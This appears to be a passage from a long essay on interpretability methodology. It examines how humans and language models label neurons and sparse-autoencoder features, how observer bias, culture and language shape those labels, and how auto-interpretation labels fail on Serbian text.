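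According to the same account, the visualisation tool caused the mistake. A program that can change any pixel finds shortcuts, and because the training pictures included so many cats and dogs, fur and whiskers appeared in the synthetic images. Cammarata's team constrained the program to stay closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses the neuron. If this account is right, the original error came mostly from a misleading display. Expectation could then have made the error persist, much as seeing a blurred image first delays recognition, but there is no direct evidence for that.

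The two readings predict different responses to pictures that are easy to make:

| Picture | If cats and cars are unrelated meanings | If the neuron detects a V shape |
|---|---|---|
| A plain V on a blank background | Little response | Strong response |
| A cat's face with a round outline and no visible V | Strong response | Weak response |
| The front of a car, redrawn without V-shaped lines | Strong response | Weak response |
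| A plain circle | No particular effect | Suppression |

A tester should measure suppression before InceptionV1 turns negative values into zeros, because after that step a circle and a blank page would give the same reading.

It is hard to decide what counts as a V. Ears, folded paper, a collar and a road running to the horizon all contain one, so a person who knows that a picture activated the neuron can usually find one. The 2020 reading included cat legs, although two legs standing apart form only an upside-down V. To avoid this bias, people who have not seen the activations should rate a few hundred ordinary pictures for how strongly V-shaped they are. If the neuron responds to V shapes, these ratings should predict its activations. If cats and cars still activate it more than other pictures with the same rating, V shape only partly explains its activations.

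Connections inside the network offer a further test. A V detector should get most of its input from earlier neurons that respond to edges and angles in any object. Separate strong inputs from neurons for cats' eyes and neurons for car windows would favour the 2020 reading. It is quite possible that the neuron generally prefers V shapes but responds somewhat more to cats and cars, in which case "one meaning" and "two meanings" would both be defensible descriptions.

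A comment on the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a hypothetical example in which a researcher who knows little thermodynamics examines a direction that tracks entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. The direction responds when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. Without the concept of entropy, the researcher concludes that the direction has two unrelated meanings rather than one.

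Labellers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and see a connection where there is none. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects as training goes on. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another case, in 雷峰网's account, runs from yellow rapeseed flowers through yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields to broccoli. But a person with some imagination can connect almost any two things in four steps. Anyone with copies of the model saved during training can check whether the "iy" stages appeared in that order. If they did, that explanation is more convincing than a chain made up afterwards. A useful control would be to ask people to write such chains for randomly paired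 concepts and see whether judges can tell them from the real ones.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as a single job. He also reports that when he looked harder at jobs that seemed unrelated, he nearly always found a link. For example, a "Titanic" neuron often turned out to be predicting the word "boat", which his tool had missed because it only analysed earlier text.

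That may be the correct explanation of the Titanic neuron. But taking a second look at only the neurons that failed can raise the share judged to have a single function and never lower it. Suppose 80 of 100 neurons seem to have a single function, and a closer look finds one for 12 of the other 20, raising the score to 92%. If an equally close look at the 80 had found unrelated functions in 10 of them, the score would have been 82%. Cammarata thinks weak activations mostly add related things, which would make the correction small. A blind audit of both groups would settle whether it is.

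Evidence from other groups partly supports him. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts together in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, but an automatic label based on its activating inputs doesn't include "John". A labeller would call this neuron a mixture if they judged it by its inputs but clean if they judged it by its output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees about neurons on theoretical grounds, chiefly that packing unrelated things into them would cause too much interference. She still expects such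 packing in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

Most published replies challenge what follows from the essay and leave the V shape alone. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives three of them:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and one that makes the underlying problems no easier.
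- Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the understood share of what happens inside the best models at under 0.01%.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because one can name nearly every part of a machine without knowing how the parts work together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives an idea of the remaining work by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3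 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. testingthewaters proposed a harder standard for labels, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does.

People on both sides have reasons to want a particular answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Several of the sceptics, including Nanda, have spent years on SAEs, and that work would matter less if neurons were readable as they are. None of this is evidence about neuron 4e:55. Cammarata also gave up a conclusion that had helped make his name, while people are usually biased towards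 keeping such conclusions. The V-shape reading seems more likely than not to capture part of what the neuron does, but the case for it needs ratings from people who don't know what answer to expect.

### Blinding, random choice and fixed labels

Blinding works against all three routes if it hides enough. The studies that hid which SAE a feature came from guarded against favouritism, but their raters could still expect certain concepts. Preventing that also requires hiding why someone chose the feature and what others have called it. None of those studies included raters who knew the source, so they can't show how much difference the blinding made. The 36% from clinical trials is the nearest estimate, but it could be far too high or too low for features.

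Choosing features at random stops researchers from presenting only the ones that came out best, but a labeller can misread a random feature as easily as a famous one. The typical case can also look very different from the famous ones. In Bricken and colleagues' human ratings of a small language model, as Cammarata recounts, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata's own figure of 90% comes from a different model, with better tools and a different standard, so we can't tell from the two numbers how much of the improvement is due to the networks and how much to the observers. Giving the same blinded raters a random mixture of old and new neurons, displayed with the same tools, would partly answer that question.

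Fixing the label before the test has the most impressive numbers to support it, although they come from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary papers with registered reports, for which a journal accepts the plan before anyone collects the data. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

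For a feature, the plan would state the label, the activation threshold, and a few borderline inputs with the predicted response to each. For the label "V shape", those inputs would have to include collars and cat legs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, takes a step towards this by using written descriptions to predict when neurons respond. It also compares neurons with random directions. A failed prediction is harder to explain away than a puzzling example, if nobody rewrites the description after seeing the result.

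## How culture and language change the labels people give

Blinding can hide why a researcher chose a feature, but a labeller's native language and upbringing can still influence the label. If everyone on a team grew up with the same festivals and the same words for emotions, they may all choose the same label when two fit equally well, such as "red lantern" and "New Year celebration".

No published study appears to have asked people from different cultures to name the same network features. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies in which people sorted words, named containers, judged photographs or rated conversations. It supports the claim that culture can change a name more strongly than it supports any estimate of how often culture would change the name of a feature.

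Culture here means the beliefs, values and habits that a group shares. Researchers usually record country or ethnic background as a stand-in for culture, a crude measure because people within one country differ so much. Language is a partly separate influence, since a bilingual person can label the same feature in either language.

### Grouping by kind or by relationship

People asked which two of a monkey, a panda and a banana go together might pick the monkey and the panda, because both are animals, or the monkey and the banana, because monkeys eat bananas. Labellers face a similar choice. If a feature's top images show postmen and policemen in uniform, one labeller might label it by the kind of person ("public servants") and another by a relationship ("people dressed for their job"). Testing the feature on a picture of a chef in whites would help to decide between these labels, because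 a chef is dressed for the job but isn't usually a public servant.

In *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004) gave 43 European American students and 250 Chinese students ten sets of three words and had them choose a pair from each set. To separate culture from language, they randomly assigned the Chinese students to take the test in Chinese or English. Each student's score was the number of pairs chosen by relationship minus the number chosen by kind. The Americans clearly preferred kinds. None of the Chinese groups did, and most preferred relationships.

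The size of such a difference is easier to judge as an effect size:

d = difference between the two groups' average scores ÷ typical spread of scores within a group

The table converts the published test statistics into d. The last column gives the chance that a random person from the more relational group scores higher than a random person from the other group, where 50% means no difference. These percentages are approximate because they are based on the assumption that scores were spread similarly in both groups.

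| More relational group | Compared with | d | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland and Taiwan Chinese in the US, tested in English | European Americans | 0.60 | 66% |
| Hong Kong and Singapore Chinese in the US, tested in English | European Americans | 0.70 | 69% |
| Students in Beijing, tested in Chinese | Students in Beijing, tested in English | 0.42 | 62% |
| Mainland and Taiwan Chinese in the US, tested in Chinese | The same population, tested in English | 0.98 | 76% |

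These effects are medium to large by the standards of psychology, but in the first row culture accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. The rest is variation between people in the same group. Mainland students who took the test in English in the US averaged near zero, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 on a scale from −10 to +10. Strong preferences in both directions must have been common among them.

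The language of the test affected students' answers about as much as culture did. If this carries over to features, a bilingual labeller might name the same feature differently depending on the language of the instructions. But language had no significant effect on students from Hong Kong and Singapore, where children typically start learning English very early. In a second experiment, 57 students in Beijing and 59 in Hong Kong took the test in both languages, about two weeks apart. The Beijing students again gave more relationship-based answers in Chinese, while the Hong Kong students again showed no such shift.

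In the first experiment, 14 of the 30 possible pairs counted as relationships and 11 as kinds, so picking at random would score about +1. A slightly positive average therefore isn't evidence of a preference, though this can't explain the differences between groups, who all saw the same words. Ji and colleagues balanced the words in the second experiment, but it had no American participants. The question also asked which two words were most closely "related", and the Chinese translation, *guānlián*, may suggest association more strongly than the English word does. The Hong Kong result counts against translation as the explanation for the group differences, but doesn't rule it out.

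Saalbach and Imai (2007), in *Scope of Linguistic Influence*, objected that studies of bilingual people can't separate the effects of language from those of culture. Hong Kong students may answer more like Americans because Hong Kong is more Westernised, or because English has shaped how they think since childhood. Saalbach and Imai instead compared Chinese and German speakers on four kinds of task. For a target such as "flower", the alternatives included a thing of a similar kind (tree), a thing that goes with it (vase) and an unrelated thing (shoe). The two groups differed in some tasks, but the differences were tiny compared with how much both groups relied on kinds and on relationships. Saalbach and Imai also cite experiments by Lin and Murphy in which well-educated young Americans made considerable use of relationships.

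Comparisons of East Asians with Westerners also leave out most of the world. An analytic viewer concentrates on the main objects in a scene, while a holistic viewer pays more attention to the background. Cenek, Halamkova and colleagues (2025) tracked eye movements over pictures of scenes in seven samples and found the most analytic style among participants from Ghana and Türkiye, who were expected to fall in the middle. A labeller's country may therefore be a poor guide to what they will notice.

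The effect on feature labels is probably smaller than 0.6. Ji and colleagues designed their sets of words so that people could group them either by kind or by relationship, while a feature's twenty top-activating passages often rule out one of the two.

### Where languages draw the line

Languages also divide up ordinary objects differently. In *Knowing versus Naming*, Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999) asked speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin to name 60 everyday containers. The most common English names were *jar*, for 19 objects, and *bottle*, for 16. Spanish speakers used *frasco* for 28 of the objects, and Mandarin speakers used *píng* for 40. Yet when the same groups sorted the containers by similarity, they agreed much more than they had on names, so they evidently saw similar resemblances despite using different words.

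If a feature responds to both jars and bottles, a Mandarin speaker can label it *píng*, while an English speaker has to write "jars and bottles", find a broader word such as "containers", or conclude that the feature has two meanings. A count of how many features have a single meaning, such as Cammarata's estimate of 90%, could therefore depend on the language the counter speaks.

Grammar provides categories too. Mandarin speakers put a word called a classifier between a number and a noun, and Saalbach and Imai list snakes, fish, ropes, rivers, ties and roads among the things that take the classifier *tiáo*. All are long and thin, and most are flexible. So Mandarin speakers use one classifier for much of what Hernandez and colleagues' crowd workers called "brown snakes", "long, thin objects" and "chains, poles and animals".

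That might make the shape easier to notice, but the benefit is probably small, and most Mandarin-speaking labellers would likely still write "snake". Zhang and Schmitt found that Chinese speakers rated objects with the same classifier as more similar than English speakers did. Saalbach and Imai later repeated the comparison with a wider range of tasks, including one that asked people to infer an unseen property of an object, and concluded that classifiers hardly change people's concepts of everyday objects.

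Words for emotions vary more widely, and they matter more for features people want to use in safety work. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) searched 2,474 languages from 20 families for words that name more than one emotion (*Emotion Semantics Show Both Cultural Variation and Universal Structure*). In Persian, for example, *ænduh* can mean grief or regret, while in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* can mean grief or anxiety. All the families, however, separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and calm ones from intense ones.

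A feature that responds to both grief and regret might look like one emotion to a Persian speaker, whose language has a word that covers both, and two to an English speaker. This is only a possibility, because people can use one word for two concepts without confusing them. English speakers, for example, use "funny" for both jokes and strange smells.

Translation can also hide a disagreement. Ji and colleagues mention two Chinese words for pride, the usually negative *jiāo'ào* and the positive *zìháo*. Both translate into English as "pride". If one labeller used the first and another the second, a researcher who compared English translations would record perfect agreement. It would be safer to ask both labellers whether new passages, such as a boastful speech and a parent's letter about a child's graduation, should activate the feature.

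### Local knowledge and ways of explaining behaviour

Culture also affects what people know about. *The Tree of Life* (López, Atran and colleagues, 1997) compared the Itza' Maya of Guatemala with university students in Michigan. Each group sorted mammals from its own surroundings, and both produced groupings much like those of scientific biology, but they reasoned from the groupings differently. When told that two very different mammals could catch a disease, the students tended to conclude that mammals in general could catch it. The Itza' were less likely to rely on how different the animals were, and often considered how the animals lived and how a disease might spread between them.

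The Itza' live among these animals and the students mostly didn't, so the difference might come from expertise rather than culture. Bailenson, Shum and colleagues (2002) checked this in *A Bird's Eye View* by adding American bird experts to the comparison. The American experts sorted birds more like the Itza' than like American students, and some of their reasoning was also about ecology, so at least part of the apparent cultural difference was due to knowledge.

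This suggests that people's familiarity with a subject may affect their labels more than their nationality does. For example, a farmer from Kerala might label a feature that responds to text about monsoon farming "transplanting rice seedlings", while office workers in Delhi and Chicago might both label it "agriculture".

People from different cultures also tend to explain behaviour differently, which could affect how they label features about human conduct. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) summarises studies in which Americans tended to explain actions by someone's character or beliefs, while people in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China put more weight on social roles, norms and circumstances. An observer who focuses on character might attribute a bank robbery to the kind of person the robber is, while one who focuses on circumstances might mention economic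 hardship. Peters and Carman warn that sorting cultures into "individualist" and "collectivist" risks stereotyping people, and note that both kinds of culture exist within countries.

Suppose the top passages for a feature all describe employees who falsify accounts because a manager has set impossible targets. One labeller might write "dishonesty" and another "pressure from superiors". Checking whether the feature also activates on a passage about an honest employee with the same manager would help show which label fits better. The choice matters to a safety team looking for deception features, because a "pressure" feature would miss lies told without such pressure.

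### Judgements of the same pictures and texts

The evidence closest to feature labelling comes from Dollar Street, a collection of 38,000 photographs of household objects in 54 countries. The people who took the photographs in their own homes supplied the original labels. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023), ten annotators from South East Asia examined about 14,000 of the photographs and disagreed with the labels of 2,476. The researchers then asked people in several other countries about those labels.

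People from the photograph's own region disagreed with the label slightly more often than outsiders did (49.1% versus 46.8% of the time, a d of about 0.05). If the labels reflected local usage, locals should have disagreed less often. Disagreement varied far more with the object in the picture. Annotators disagreed with "toilet paper" 88.4% of the time and with "medication" 10% of the time.

The paper's main text reports 79 annotators from six countries, but its appendix lists 44 from five countries (India, Nigeria, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States). The 12,507 judgements average about five per picture, which fits the appendix's description of one annotator per country for each picture.

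The result is good evidence against a large regional effect on labels for household objects, but the design could have missed smaller or more specific ones:

- The regions were as broad as "Asia" and "the Americas", so an annotator could count as local to a photograph taken thousands of miles away.
- With one person per country for each picture, nobody can tell whether a Nigerian who rejects a particular label is expressing a common Nigerian view or a personal one.
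- A photograph entered the test only if an annotator from South East Asia had objected to its label. A label that sounded odd only to Brazilians would never have come up.

People may also accept a name that they would never have chosen. *Computer Vision Datasets and Models Exhibit Cultural and Linguistic Diversity in Perception* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023) compares free-form captions for the same pictures in seven languages. Sets of captions from several languages mentioned more objects, more attributes and about a quarter more relationships between objects than sets from a single language. A group of labellers who speak different languages might therefore think of more candidate labels. But much of the extra detail would probably be left out of a feature label, because the label has to describe what many pictures share.

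For labels such as "toxic" or "harmful request", ratings of text are more relevant than pictures of objects. DICES (Aroyo and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of safety ratings for conversations with a chatbot. In one part, 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic groups rated the same 350 conversations. In another, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In D3CODE (Davani and colleagues, 2024), more than 4,000 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of about 4,500 English sentences. The ratings differed substantially between regions, and these differences were related to the raters' individual moral values.

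Collecting many ratings of the same text makes it possible to compare culture with ordinary individual difference. Suppose 70% of Indian raters and 50% of American raters call a certain conversation unsafe. (These numbers are invented.)

| Two raters chosen at random | Chance that they disagree |
|---|---|
| Two Indians | 42% |
| Two Americans | 50% |
| One Indian and one American | 50% |

A modest cultural difference could have little effect on whether two labellers agree and still decide the final label. An American would disagree with an Indian no more often than with another American, so comparing only pairs of raters might not reveal the difference. But a panel of 101 Indians would almost certainly vote "unsafe", while a panel of 101 Americans could go either way. Adding raters averages out personal quirks but not a tendency that the whole panel shares.

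### Who writes and rates the labels

Large panels of feature raters tend to come from one country. For *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen and colleagues accepted only workers based in the United States. Combining several answers per picture can't correct for anything those workers have in common. The researchers also acknowledge that they couldn't improve the workers' subject knowledge, so the ratings might favour simple descriptions over accurate ones that need expertise. Workers unfamiliar with Diwali, for example, could rate "colourful lights" above "Diwali decorations".

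Researchers in neighbouring fields have the same problem, and many don't report enough to show how serious it is. Peters and Carman reviewed 206 studies in which people judged explanations of AI decisions, though none of these studies was specifically about naming features. They found that:

- 93.7% of the studies showed no awareness that cultural differences might limit their results.
- 48.1% gave no information about participants' cultural background.
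- Of the 107 that did, 81.3% had only participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and the United States was by far the most common.

About 70% of those 107 studies nevertheless drew conclusions about people or users in general. Recruiting online doesn't automatically diversify a sample. Peters and Carman cite research suggesting that about 80% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the source of many feature labels and ratings, are in the United States.

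Most public feature labels are in English, whatever the language of the text that activates the feature. An English label can describe a feature for Swahili proverbs well. But the examples may be mostly English too, and then the labeller can't see how the feature behaves in other languages. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found that features with machine-written labels missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English.

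Testing the effect of culture directly would not be difficult. Researchers could take 100 random features, recruit 30 labellers in each of three countries, and show everyone the same examples in a language they read well. Each labeller would write a label and then predict which of 20 new inputs activate the feature. If people from the same country agreed on 80% of the predictions and people from different countries agreed on 79%, culture would hardly matter for most features. If people from different countries agreed on only 65%, using labellers from only one country would be a serious problem. Giving some bilingual labellers the instructions in a different language would help separate the effect of language from that of culture.

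Such a study should report features about objects, emotions and moral judgements separately, because an average over all 100 features could hide differences between these groups. The evidence on household objects suggests that culture will make little difference to labels such as "toothbrush", but it is a much weaker basis for expecting the same of labels such as "insult".

### A neuron named "Jesus Christ"

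In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) gave the name "Jesus Christ neuron" to a neuron in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The neuron responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name. A synthetic image designed to activate it strongly shows Jesus as a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary.

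The name "Jesus" is reasonable, and it comes easily to someone who grew up around churches and connects a plain wooden cross with him. A Muslim observer might make that connection less readily, because Islam honours Jesus as a prophet but mainstream Islamic teaching holds that he was not crucified. That observer might see crosses and crowns of thorns as signs of a religion rather than of a man, and find "Christianity" the obvious label. A historian of European painting might write "Christian art". Many Muslims would write "Jesus", though, and many Christians would write "Christianity".

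These labels make different predictions:

| Input | "Jesus Christ" | "Christianity" | "Christian art" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written name "Jesus" on a blank page | Strong response | Strong response | Weak response |
| A photograph of a congregation, with no cross or picture of Jesus | Weak response | Strong response | Weak response |
| A Renaissance painting of a saint | Weak response | Strong response | Strong response |
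| The words "Isa, son of Maryam", his name in Islam | Strong response | Weak response | Weak response |

A weak response to the last test wouldn't show much, because CLIP was trained mostly on English captions and may never have connected "Isa" with Jesus. But a strong response would be compelling evidence that the neuron responds to the person across religions. An observer who knew only the Christian name would be unlikely to think of this test, which is a reason to have people from different backgrounds suggest inputs as well as labels.

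The same work describes a "Middle East" neuron that is associated with terrorism. The name implies that the neuron detects the region and that the link to terrorism is incidental. Someone who lives in Amman might look at the same evidence and label the neuron "foreign news coverage of the Middle East". If that label predicted the neuron's activations better, it would also make clearer that the neuron may be unreliable for recognising pictures of ordinary life in the region.

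### Features that represent cultures

Researchers use "cultural bias in interpretability" to describe both features that respond to text about a culture and labels that vary with the labeller's culture, so the two are easy to confuse. If labellers in Athens and Beijing give the same feature different names, the difference comes from the labellers, because the feature's activations are the same for both.

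Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for features that represent 14 cultures, from the United States to Assam. They gave each feature a score for each culture:

specificity = average activation on text about this culture − average activation on text about the other cultures

The researchers also compared each feature's activation on the same questions with and without the cultural information. One feature, number 7016 in layer 20, was far more active on text about China than on text about any other place. When they removed the ten highest-ranked features from one important layer, accuracy on questions about culture fell from 0.57 to 0.31, while removing random features made almost no difference.

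These features clearly matter to the model's answers, but "Chinese culture" may be the wrong name for one of them. The example questions name the country, as in "What is the most famous traditional sport in China?", and so do the paraphrases that the researchers used to rule out a response to particular words. A feature that responded only to the name "China" would score highly on specificity, become more active when the name appeared, and still respond to every such paraphrase. Removing it would also lower accuracy, because the model might fail to identify which country the question was about. Testing the feature on a description of Qingming grave-sweeping that never mentions China, and on a table of Chinese steel exports, would help to distinguish a feature for the culture from one for the country's name.

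*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies a similar method to models that answer questions about pictures. It identifies neurons from their activity on questions about particular cultures, then switches them off and measures the change in the answers. This can show that a neuron matters for questions about Indonesian food, for example. But a person choosing whether to label it "Indonesian food", "rice dishes" or "food served on banana leaves" still needs to know what other things look similar.

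## Language models as labellers

Language models now write most feature labels, a procedure researchers call auto-interpretation. Because these models learned from text written by people with their own cultural backgrounds, their labels may reflect human naming habits.

### What goes into the prompt and what comes back

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the basic method of auto-interpretation in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. According to Paulo and colleagues, Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2, a much weaker model, and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 was also used to test the explanation, by predicting from it the neuron's activations in a given passage. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the explanation scored.

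Current prompts can create expectations of their own. Van der Ben and colleagues asked the labeller what "concept, pattern, or behavior" the feature detects, which assumes there is one, though they also told it to say so if the pattern was unclear. Their sample answer, "Mathematical equations and formulas", may encourage the labeller to name a topic rather than a particular word. Paulo and colleagues told their labeller that it needn't mention uninformative examples. That is sensible when a few passages are noise, but it also lets the labeller ignore passages that don't fit its label.

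A language model usually answers with a phrase or a sentence. One of Paulo and colleagues' labels, "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", scored 0.95 for detection. Another begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers most nouns in English, and scored 0.68. A person who couldn't find a better label might have left the second feature unlabelled.

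Testing labels costs far more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing a million labels would cost $200, while checking each one against 100 passages would cost about $5,900 with the cheaper of two models and $55,000 with the other. Larger models wrote better labels up to a point, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than the open model Llama 3.1 70B. Asking Llama to reason step by step before answering raised the cost without significantly improving the labels.

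Some newer systems let the labeller experiment. *SAGE* (2025) uses GPT-5 as explainer, designer, analyzer and reviewer, and starts with ten top passages and four candidate labels. Keeping four candidates open should help it avoid the mistake of Wason's students, who tested only their first idea. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that a language model still makes the final judgement in such systems, so its errors may go unnoticed.

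### Learning to name from people

The plainest case of a machine taking on human naming habits is MILAN, an automatic labeller for image networks. Hernandez and colleagues trained it on the descriptions that their crowd workers had written for thousands of neurons. For a new neuron, MILAN looks for the description d that gives the highest value of

log p(d | highlighted regions) − log p(d)

(in simplified form). The first term measures how likely a worker is to write d after seeing the highlighted regions, and the second measures how likely a worker is to write d about any neuron.

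Suppose a neuron responds to whiskers. Given the pictures, workers might write "animals" 20% of the time and "whiskers" 5% of the time. But they write "animals" for 10% of all neurons and "whiskers" for only 0.1%. The pictures make "animals" twice as likely and "whiskers" 50 times as likely, so MILAN chooses "whiskers". (These numbers are invented.)

The subtraction corrects the workers' habit of falling back on stock phrases, but it can't supply a concept they lacked. If none of them ever recognised a pattern as lens flare, MILAN has no examples of when to use the term.

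The habits of a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 are harder to trace because it learned from a vast range of text. The labeller that output "adjectives describing size" instead of the single word "small" did what many people would do, but this doesn't prove that it learned to do so from people.

A labelling model can also learn naming biases from another model's labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) fine-tunes a labeller on Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o-mini wrote. If GPT-4o-mini tends to name the topic of a passage when the feature responds to a single word, the new labeller starts out with the same tendency. A later training stage, guided by the features' activations, may correct some of these errors.

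### Machine labels against human labels

Machine labels score at least as high as human ones in published tests. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama and Claude were similar to a human's. The research lab Transluce reported in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024) that machine descriptions of neurons scored 0.61 on its own metric and human ones 0.55. In a 2026 test, human experts scored 58%, and two automated methods scored 82% and 84%.

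Language models may write better labels than people because they don't get tired or bored. But when a language model also does the scoring, a label succeeds if it helps that model predict correctly, which could favour the way language models write. A person might label a feature "boilerplate", which a colleague would understand. A language model might write "standardised legal or administrative phrases, often at the end of a document", which gives the scoring model more to match against each passage. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that current scores don't account for length, although they think shorter labels are generally more useful.

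The scores do partly agree with human opinion. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted passages, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with detection scores and 0.69 with scores from fuzzing, a related test in which a model judges whether the right words in a passage are highlighted. This shows that people and models tend to favour the same labels, but it doesn't compare labels written by people with labels written by models.

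In a rewording experiment by van der Ben and colleagues, detection scores barely depended on how a label was phrased, but fuzzing scores did, with reliability coefficients of only 0.24 and 0.27 across rewordings. This may partly be because fuzzing scores in the smaller model averaged about 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, which left little real difference between features to measure. The experiment couldn't reveal a preference for machine wording, because Gemini Flash wrote and scored all the rewordings.

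A better test would have people reword the machine labels and a language model reword the human labels, without changing the meaning. Both people and models would then score all the versions. If the human labels scored as well as the machine labels once a model had reworded them, the metric was rewarding style. If they still scored lower when people did the scoring, the machine labels would probably be better.

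### The same sentences in Serbian

Karne chose Serbian to test English labels because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert text from one to the other without changing a word, so any difference between the two versions must come from the script.

Karne took 300 sentences from news, instructional and travel texts, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Claude wrote paraphrases, and two native speakers of each language checked and corrected them. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged, but only 71% of the Serbian ones. Karne ran every version through Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token.

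The test included only features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The two differ in language, alphabet and wording, so a feature that responds to both probably responds to something in the meaning. Karne looked up each feature's label on Neuronpedia and used a language model to discard labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language. This removed a third of the labels that Claude Sonnet had written. The remaining labels, such as "musical instruments" or "tourism", imply that the feature should respond to the same content in any language.

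The table shows how often these features were inactive on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | Reworded English | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English, averaged over the two Serbian scripts. They missed Serbian in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as in Latin script. Paraphrasing the Serbian sentences made little difference. In the smallest model tested, which has a billion parameters, features in the last layer examined missed 54% of the Serbian, nine times the 6% they missed of the reworded English.

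The small gap at layer 16 may be due more to the features than to Serbian. The features selected at that layer were active on about 22% of unrelated English sentences, compared with 5% or 6% at layer 53. Some of the layer 16 features must respond to something much more common than their labels suggest, which would tend to appear in Serbian too.

The cross-language gaps are upper bounds because of how Karne chose the features. Suppose some features work well in English and Russian but badly in Serbian, and just as many work well in Serbian but badly in English. The selection rule would include the first group and exclude the second. The test would then show far more misses in Serbian, although the features as a whole worked equally well in both languages. Choosing features by their response to Serbian would probably have made English look worse.

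The comparison between the alphabets doesn't have this problem, because neither Serbian version was used in the selection. The model splits Cyrillic words into slightly more tokens (2.3 per word, against 2.0 for Latin), but this accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how many active features the two versions shared. A more likely reason is how much of each kind of text the model saw in training. Serbian makes up roughly 0.2% of web pages, against 6–7% for Russian and over 40% for English, and by one estimate about 70% of written Serbian is in the Latin alphabet. The order of the miss rates matches the order of these shares, but four kinds of text are too few to establish the cause.

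### A wrong label or a limited feature

A miss can occur because the label is wrong about what the feature responds to, or because the label names the right concept but the feature doesn't respond to that concept in Serbian. Two of Karne's examples show the difference. In both, the feature was active on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version.

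- Claude labelled a feature "mice", and the sentence was about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes. The label fits, so the feature itself seems to be limited.
- Claude labelled another feature "emergency preparedness", and the sentence was about negotiators who were unsure what some prisoners wanted. The label doesn't fit the sentence even in English, so something else must have activated the feature there.

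Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's top-activating examples in 92% of cases, but only 58% of the missed sentences at least partly contained the concept it named. The other 42% did not contain the concept, so the label's failure on those sentences did not depend on Serbian.

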